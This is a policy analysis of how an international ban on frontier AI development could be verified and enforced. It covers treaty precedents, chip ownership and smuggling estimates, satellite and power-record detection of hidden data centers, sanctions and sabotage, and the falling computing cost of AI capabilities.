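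Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and said the IAEA had to keep its information confidential. Iran has an interest in making these arguments because they excuse it from inspections, but its fear is not unreasonable. It has been bombed twice, and an attacker could use an inspector's report on surviving equipment to choose targets.

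The strikes probably set back enrichment more than another round of sanctions would have, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. If other states bombed a secret data center, they could lose track of its chips in the same way, because the owner might save some of them and would have little reason to say where they were.

No other party has left the NPT over Iran, though Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow suit if Iran built a bomb. Iran itself may leave. Its legislators were debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, a senior legislator said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе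 из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

### What separated survival from collapse

The 2015 deal and the NPT need separate rows here, because the deal collapsed and the NPT did not.

| Agreement | Parties | What happened | Could others respond without leaving? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | About 190 | North Korea left and built bombs | Yes, with sanctions and American protection for its neighbors | Nobody else left |
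| INF Treaty | Two main parties | Russia deployed a banned missile | Yes, with missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States left and the treaty ended |
| Iran nuclear deal | Seven states and the EU | The United States left and restored sanctions | Barely; a European trade channel achieved almost nothing | Iran stopped keeping to the limits |
| NPT | About 190 | Iran enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs | Yes, with sanctions and a deal, though two states turned to force | Nobody had left by November 2026, but inspectors had lost access |

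Having many parties helps a treaty survive a departure only if the remaining ones still get what they joined for. The Iran deal had seven states, but Iran had joined mainly to escape sanctions. When the United States left, Iran lost most of that benefit, because American sanctions scared off most foreign companies even though Europe had lifted its own. When North Korea left the NPT, Brazil and Sweden still had the assurance they cared about, that their neighbors would not build bombs.

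A government may leave a treaty even when it could respond to a violation from within. The United States had a legal way to respond to Russia's missile without leaving the INF Treaty, but it left anyway. Responding from within probably works best when the government also has other reasons to stay. Japan, for example, would have risked its alliance with the United States and its supply of nuclear fuel by leaving the NPT.

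These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. But they suggest that, in judging whether an agreement will fail politically, counting violators is less useful than asking whose restraint each party wants in return for its own.

### Who holds AI chips and who makes them

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data set as of March 2025, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an American share of about 80% in one of its scenarios. Chinese purchases may have changed the balance since then. The Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in August 2025 and approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 in December, according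 to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026).

An AI ban could have 100 parties and still resemble the INF Treaty, because two of them would hold about 90% of the computing power.

The AI chip industry relies on American designers, Taiwanese factories, Dutch lithography machines, South Korea for most of its high-bandwidth memory, and Japan for other machines and materials. China is trying to replace all of these. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The more chips China can make for itself, the less a cutoff would harm it, and the less the threat of one would deter it from leaving a ban.

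### Which absences a ban could survive

A ban without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI chips and the companies closest to superintelligence. The other parties would have no means of restraining those companies. They might still gain something from coordinating on safety, but they would not have a ban on frontier development in any useful sense.

China's absence would be almost as serious, though its effects would take longer to appear. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets 12 months from an economic model in which China, or any other follower, starts six months behind. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods, and it has less left to copy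 as the gap closes. The 81% figure comes from fitting the model to an assumed catch-up time, so it isn't independent evidence that the United States would have a year.

American officials already argue against stopping on the grounds that China would not join. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank recommends talks with China, including on what kind of threat should trigger a slowdown. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, expects at most narrow cooperation on the worst risks.

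A ban could survive the absence of a mid-sized state, but this depends heavily on the training cap. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Each allotment equals at least 80,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% use could reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours but would need about a year to reach 10²⁷. A Gulf state that stayed outside a ban with a low cap could therefore exceed the cap within hours. It would still depend on foreign suppliers for more chips and spare parts, and it has fewer experienced researchers than the United States or China. Those two countries together could put heavy pressure on it long before it reached the frontier.

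A ban needs the few countries that supply the chip industry almost as much as it needs the two leaders, however many chips they own themselves. If the Netherlands stayed out and sold lithography machines to anyone, or South Korea did the same with memory, other non-parties could keep adding chips. Taiwan would be especially difficult to include because China would not accept it as a sovereign party to a treaty. One precedent is the IAEA's inspection of Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement involving the United States, although the United Nations does not recognize Taiwan as a state.

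Many small states could stay out without doing much harm. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centers built for AI. The others could not train a frontier model. But companies might move chips or staff to a country outside the ban, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules. Controls on chip exports would limit this better than signatures from 150 governments, provided the controls also covered remote use, because a company in a non-party state can rent chips located elsewhere.

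### How much time others would have to respond

Even if both the United States and China joined, each would need time to respond to the other's cheating. In Gan's model, the response is to resume development. That threat is credible if a government would rather accept the extra risk than lose its position, but carrying it out would end the ban.

Warning time shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months even while frontier development is paused, so a cheater that waits longer can use more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. With less warning, deterring cheating requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8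 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

A rival that had the same computing power as the leader but started six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Selling China more chips would therefore make it more dangerous if it violated the agreement, even if the sales helped bring it in.

The exact months depend on payoffs and costs that Gan assumes, and nobody knows the real ones. Whatever the real values are, a ban that lets countries keep installing chips makes a later breakout faster. Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue under monitoring, so their ban would have this problem too, though limiting new installations would lessen it.

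Gan also finds that the agreement would last 25.5 months if both countries verifiably carried out matching safety research. Each would then have more to lose by ending it and less to gain by breaking out. But in the model, both countries racing is always a stable outcome, because neither would want to stop if it expected the other to continue.

### Sanctions, trade pressure and sabotage

Scher and colleagues propose a sequence of responses that starts with diplomacy. A party accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The treaty's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up chips, or call for sanctions. If these failed, it could recommend "Protective Actions" to disrupt the party's AI project, which at the extreme would presumably mean disabling or destroying data centers.

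Five days is fast compared with the nuclear cases, where the Security Council took years to impose its first sanctions on North Korea. The procedure's weak point is that either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies and access to everything the inspectors collected, but the council would be unlikely to punish either country. The procedure would work much better against a third country that both wanted to stop.

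Using force against a small state would be dangerous, and using it against the United States or China would be far more dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a preventive war with a peer or near-peer would probably be extremely damaging to the United States. The bombing of Iran shows that two powerful states will attack a weaker one's nuclear program, but it is weak evidence of whether the United States would bomb a Chinese data center.

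Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that could work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that if one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It is attractive for enforcing a ban because a government could stop a violator without racing to develop the technology itself.

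A nuclear attack is hard to miss, which helps deterrence. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not be able to tell how close an AI project is to success. They might act too late, or attack a harmless project because of bad intelligence. A successful cyberattack might also delay a project by only a few weeks if the victim had backup copies and spare chips. A state that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide and disperse its data centers, which would make inspection harder. The threat of sabotage therefore works best against large, visible projects, which would already be the easiest to verify under a ban.

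Trade pressure is less dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to obtain a mutual deal by threatening to "throttle" China's AI progress. The most obvious way to do that is to withhold chips. If the United States relaxed its chip restrictions as part of a ban, it could punish Chinese cheating by restoring them, without resuming AI development itself.

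The threat has to be believable, and recent American policy has made it less so. Under the August 2025 deal that Bauerle Danzman describes, Nvidia and AMD could sell chips to China if 15% of the revenue went to the US Treasury, down from the 20% President Trump first asked for. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that American chip controls were for sale. China can also retaliate. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025, which threatened production in much of Western industry, and the two governments then negotiated a truce. Pressure of this kind might lead both sides to negotiate, but it could also convince China that it must make its own chips before it agrees to anything.

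### Exit clauses

Finke doubts that great powers would face strong material penalties for breaking an AI agreement. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless each party held one of the digital keys that the others' AI infrastructure needed to run, and so could shut it down. With mainly its reputation at stake, a government that felt trapped might violate the agreement, so Finke recommends letting parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as the NPT does.

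The proposed notice period is four months. Finke imagines a non-party that has fallen well behind but buys enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so parties that gave notice when building began could be free to resume by the time the facility was ready. In an earlier survey of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

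A four-month notice period would protect parties from a non-party that was advancing quickly, but it would leave them little time to persuade a reluctant party to stay. Diplomats spent more than four years trying to save the INF Treaty after the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it. A longer notice period would allow more time for persuasion, but it could keep the other parties bound by the ban while a non-party caught up.

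The parties could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance to raise the training cap together when a non-party approached it. Naval treaties of the 1930s had such clauses. When Japan refused to join the 1936 London treaty, the United States, Britain and France raised their limit on battleship guns from 14 to 16 inches and kept the treaty's other terms for a while. Raising the training cap together would likewise preserve inspections and some restraint. But such a clause would let a non-party drive up everyone's limit, and each increase would bring the cap closer to the dangerous level.

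A simpler fix could prevent a repeat of North Korea's one-day notice. A ban could state that suspending a withdrawal cancels the notice already served, and that inspections continue until the full notice period has run. It could also require a departing state to surrender or shut down any chips it had received as a benefit of membership. This would be hard to enforce once the inspectors had left, so they would need to disable the chips during the notice period.

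## How many AI chips are unaccounted for and how small a hidden site can be found

Inspectors can disable the chips of a state that leaves the ban only if they know where those chips are. The rest of the ban also depends on knowing this, because owners can train whatever they like on chips that inspectors don't know about. Nobody has yet tried to monitor all the world's AI chips. The closest precedent is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China, and many have reached China anyway.

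### Chips smuggled into China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers still brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have brought in more than China made or bought legally.

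Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, made two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China, one from evidence outside the country and one from evidence inside it. The first counts chips that went missing from legal channels. Indictments and press investigations describe 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up 89% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

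Epoch AI reduced the 282,000 figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the figure to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. The upward adjustment is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling has been detected, with a range from 10% to 80% (a note to the same report puts the upper end at 60%). The true total would be ten times the detected amount at 10%, but only 1.25 times at 80%. The 25% is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

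The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, reporters from two American newspapers counted between 70 and 100 sellers and spoke to a few dozen of them. Some sold dozens of chips a month, while others described single orders of 2,000. Epoch AI therefore used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller. This method gave a median of 700,000, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

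The two estimates agree fairly well, but they share some evidence. Five of the 12 cases also appear in the evidence on resale, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging the estimates produced a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either had alone, but the real uncertainty is wider if they also share errors. The low end could be too high, because Epoch AI acknowledges that perhaps only half of the Supermicro servers, and none of Megaspeed's missing chips, went to China. The known cases would then total only about 100,000.

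Earlier estimates aren't independent either, so they don't settle the matter. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for its resale estimate. The newsletter ChinaTalk also built on their figure and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

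The export controls could tolerate a leak of this size. They were meant to keep China behind, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) judges it unlikely that smuggling could bring in the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. A ban could tolerate less smuggling. If one owner had all 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and 10²⁷ in about six weeks. In practice they are spread among many buyers, but the servers in the Supermicro case alone amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in seven months if they all ended up with one owner.

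### Whether a ban would leak less

Some of the smuggling happened because China's government had no reason to stop it. Reselling American chips is legal in China, and sellers advertised them on online marketplaces. A government that had joined a ban would have to close that market. Many buyers were ordinary businesses. One broker described a $120 million order from a maker of electrical appliances. If a ban let companies run approved models on monitored chips, they would have less reason to buy smuggled ones.

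The United States also let Nvidia sell chips across most of the world, then tried to identify the customers reselling them. Koopmanschap and Barten would instead track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing only a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider building a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years.

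Other differences would increase smuggling under a ban. Smuggled chips already sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and unmonitored chips would be scarcer under a ban and probably more expensive. Tighter rules have increased smuggling before. In April 2025, the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of banned chips in about three months after that, according to the *Financial Times*. Chinese companies can also legally rent advanced chips in other countries instead of smuggling them, which a ban would presumably prevent.

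The biggest difference from export controls is that a violator of a ban might not need to smuggle anything. A government could withhold some of the chips it already had, and export controls provide no evidence on how often that would happen. New chips would probably be diverted less often than they are now, but chips that already exist when a ban begins would be the harder problem.

Smuggling cases also tend to come to light late. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they often learn about earlier shipments too, so they eventually expose a larger share of smuggling than they stop. The Supermicro indictment describes $510 million worth of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, but prosecutors did not make the charges public until 2026. That may be soon enough to punish a smuggler, but it would be too late to stop a violator who needed those chips for only a few months.

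### Who owns the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a total computing power of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten, who take the figure from Epoch AI, report that 15.7 million of these can be traced to named companies. (They call them chips, but the figures are H100-equivalents.) The five largest owners are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, which together held 71% of the total, as Epoch AI calculated. That gives roughly the following breakdown:

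| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.1 |
| Everyone else | 3.4 |

The owners of the 15.7 million "traced" H100-equivalents were estimated from financial information; nobody followed the chips from the factory to a building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures describes dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices and using company statements and analysts' reports to work out how much each big customer had bought. This method shows who probably paid for the chips but not which country they are in, a question that Epoch AI's *FAQ* places outside the project's scope.

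Most of the 3.4 million in the last row are probably not hidden. They belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, national laboratories, and firms such as Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. The row presumably also includes the smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that none came from the biggest customers' purchases. They make up about a fifth of the row on the median estimate.

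Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is weak because errors in the total are at least as large. The total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, whose 90% ranges mostly span a factor of about two. That database also leaves out smaller chip makers and doesn't subtract worn-out chips.

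In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the world's AI chips by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, after finding that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category (*Changelog*, 2026). A government that relied on such figures to judge whether its rival was hiding chips could have been badly misled in either direction.

Chips also spend time in warehouses and on trucks. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumed that only 16 million were running, because chips take about three months to go from sale to use. Inspectors who counted only working data centers would not have found the other four million, which were in storage or transit rather than missing. The amount in transit is growing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips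 in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and about a tenth of the entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

Inspectors enforcing a ban would have better records than outside researchers do, since chip companies could be required to disclose their sales records. But those records identify only the first buyer. Nvidia knew that it had supplied Megaspeed with at least 136,000 chips, and when it checked the company's sites, it could account for 63% of them. The rest may have an innocent explanation, but this is probably the most relevant test on record, because Nvidia knew the customer and had been inside its buildings.

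### How much of the stock is on the map

It is more useful for an inspector to know where a chip is than who owns it, and outsiders have made quick progress on location. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the large AI data centers on Epoch AI's map held 15% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, the share had risen to 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the map.

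The other half is unmapped mostly because the researchers haven't put in the effort to find it, not because anyone has hidden it. They look for the largest sites first, focusing mainly on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later. They find them through news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. Many data centers below about 100 megawatts (MW) never attract that kind of attention. Since the world's stock has grown well beyond 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 10 million are probably in unmapped buildings.

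The map is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find very large sites, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find small ones. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 data centers with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 MW each. The largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A violator who wanted to stay hidden would presumably build something much smaller.

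Outsiders have also measured sites in China. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which works out to roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents. This is encouraging for inspectors, though Horinger is a commercial site, not a secret one.

### What satellites and power records register

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment. This equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI looks for cooling units together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because a warehouse or factory of the same size rarely has all three. It then estimates the site's power by counting the cooling units and their fans. The estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the real value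 about 80% of the time.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is enough to show that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but not to check a declaration. If a company declared 1 million H100-equivalents at one site, it could hide another 400,000 within that margin of error, so inspectors would still have to go inside and count.

Satellite images are most informative while a data center is being built, because little changes on the outside once it is finished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from cleared land to a nearly finished roof. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. Images of exposed foundations may also reveal how many rows of computers a hall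 will hold. Old images are easier to get than new ones, so inspectors who came to suspect a site years later could search the archives for images of its construction.

Finding an unknown site is much harder than watching a known one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even the largest data centers, those of at least 50 to 100 MW, without some idea of where to look, because the buildings can look too generic. Most of the sites on Epoch AI's map were found after other information had narrowed the search. For example, Epoch's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county and recognized the buildings.

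The main obstacle to finding hidden sites by satellite is recognizing them in the images. A government could afford the images, since commercial ones start at about $15 per square kilometer and a single pass over all of China would cost at least $140 million. The major powers also have their own satellites. Software might eventually recognize the sites, but the Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Thermal cameras may also help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat in squares 3.5 meters across, which should be fine enough to show a hot roof or cooling plant.

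Electricity records can also help identify data centers, which draw a high and nearly constant amount of power, whereas most commercial buildings use much more by day than by night. Smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so a flat load justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a site is a data center. The records are most useful in combination with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual pattern of power use. But unlike satellite images, which require no one's permission, the records are available to inspectors only with the local utility's help.

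### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site can be before these signs disappear. They assume roughly 1 MW of power per 1,000 H100-equivalents. The last two columns of the table add the time each site would need to reach the lowest and highest training caps researchers have proposed, with chips running at 40% of their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Would outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
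|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very probably, and it would be difficult to hide | 7 hours | 9–10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Often not | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Hardly ever from the outside | 9–10 months | 800 years |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container, and its air conditioning resembles the units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

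The smaller the sites inspectors look for, the more places they have to check. Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, put the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount even then. That is comparable to the 721 facilities under nuclear safeguards in 2018, so an inspectorate about the size of the nuclear one could visit them all. Above 0.1 MW there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, or 14 to 42 times the nuclear total. That range includes only buildings that people already call data centers. In the United States alone, a 0.1 MW load would not stand out among millions of commercial electricity customers.

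All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. They describe their analysis of concealment as highly uncertain.

These sizes give a first estimate of how much a cheater could do without being seen, the question that settled the technical side of the test-ban debate. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly the largest one-year training run that outsiders might miss if the violator made no special effort to hide it. A violator that successfully concealed 100,000 H100-equivalents could carry out a run ten times larger. Whether either run would be dangerous depends on how much computing power a forbidden system needs, and that amount is falling.

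Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a ban with a high cap. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a violator would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 80 MW and would be hard to hide. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to break the limit within a month, and the site could be mistaken for the back of a supermarket, so satellites alone could not enforce a cap that low.

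The limit of detection depends on a site's megawatts because cameras can pick up its cooling equipment but not its chips. Epoch AI calculates that CoreWeave's H100s need about 1.5 kilowatts each, including servers and networking, so 10 MW of equipment would contain about 7,000 of them. At Colossus 2, which has newer chips, 10 MW supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, the largest site that can escape detection will hold more computing power.

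### A test that missed four small sites

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on one piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that uses satellite images to tell whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier identified every site in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

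Four sites are too few to prove that small data centers are invisible. A classifier that could recognize half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point at which detection fails could lie anywhere in that range, or it could vary by type of building. Above 10 MW, detection may be less reliable than the test suggests, because Epoch AI knows of ordinary commercial data centers with tens of thousands of chips that lack the usual visible cooling equipment.

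Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the test or how often the program raised false alarms. A search of a whole country would depend heavily on the false alarm rate. If a country had a million buildings big enough to check, and the program wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to rule out. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, they would have 10,000. Inspectors could dismiss many of these after a second look at the images or the power records, but the inspected state would probably object to visits to the rest.

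The test was also easier than the task inspectors would face. Clymer's program had to recognize data centers that had already been identified, and there is no evidence that their owners were hiding them. Specialists who work with satellite images every day are more cautious about searching from scratch, even for sites five or ten times larger than Clymer's cutoff. So 10 MW is probably about the smallest size at which outsiders have shown they can recognize an ordinary data center, given an image of the right place.

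Intelligence agencies may do considerably better than outside researchers, because they have sharper images, intercepted communications and informants, and can combine these with supply records. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies with these resources may be able to detect smaller sites, but public information doesn't show how much smaller. The agencies' record on nuclear sites is mixed, since they took years to recognize Syria's reactor.

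## How much computing power a violator would need, and how fast that falls

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. As researchers find better training methods, the same amount of computation will train a more capable model. This algorithmic progress helps even a violator who never obtains another chip, so a ban that can tolerate a certain number of hidden chips in its first year may not be able to tolerate the same number in its fifth.

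The usual estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes this figure from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years. The strictest cap in the proposals would then allow the capabilities that the loosest allows today. After three years, sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could do what takes more than 400 now.

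Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even as violators need less computing power, inspectors could still monitor declared sites and track new chips, because both are done chip by chip. The cost would rise, though, as more owners became able to break the ban. The search for hidden sites would fail first, because a violator could use a smaller site.

Hardware is also getting cheaper, though more slowly than training methods are improving. Barnett cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much training performance each year. That increases the number of groups that can afford a violation, but it doesn't help a government that relies on chips it hid before the ban began. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given capability about 3.9-fold a year. A job that takes $30 million worth of chips today would take about $500,000 worth after three years, with better methods accounting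 for a 27-fold reduction and cheaper hardware for a 2.2-fold reduction.

The threefold rate is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of each year's published methods and public training data, from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and some methods help large models more than small ones.

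### What the fall in prices measures

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found a much faster decline. The lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

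This is the price of running a finished model, and it can fall even as the cost of training rises. A company can spend more on training to make a small model that is cheap to run, or train the small model on the answers of a large, expensive one. Prices also include profit, and thinner profit margins would not help a secret project that owns its chips. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

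The rate also depends heavily on the test. Roodman and Bye estimate it at 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that differ even between two mathematics tests, with the cost falling 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on the other.

The 13-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a violator's training run would shrink, but it is relevant to how much AI labor a violator could use. Removing the 1.3-fold improvement in hardware leaves an annual gain of about tenfold. If all of that came from more efficient models, and the violator could obtain them, the number of equally capable AI workers that the same hidden chips could run would grow about tenfold each year.

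### What the loss figures measure

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies could use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, then analyzed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

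That does not mean the computing power a violator needs is falling seven times as fast, because loss improves not only when a company finds better methods but also when it trains a larger model on more data with more chips. A small secret project could copy only the better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years' worth of research at once and quickly enlarged its training runs. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the computing power a violator needs may now be falling faster than threefold a year.

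Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Most of that improvement came after pretraining, largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Capability indexes don't show the sudden change that appears in the loss data, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

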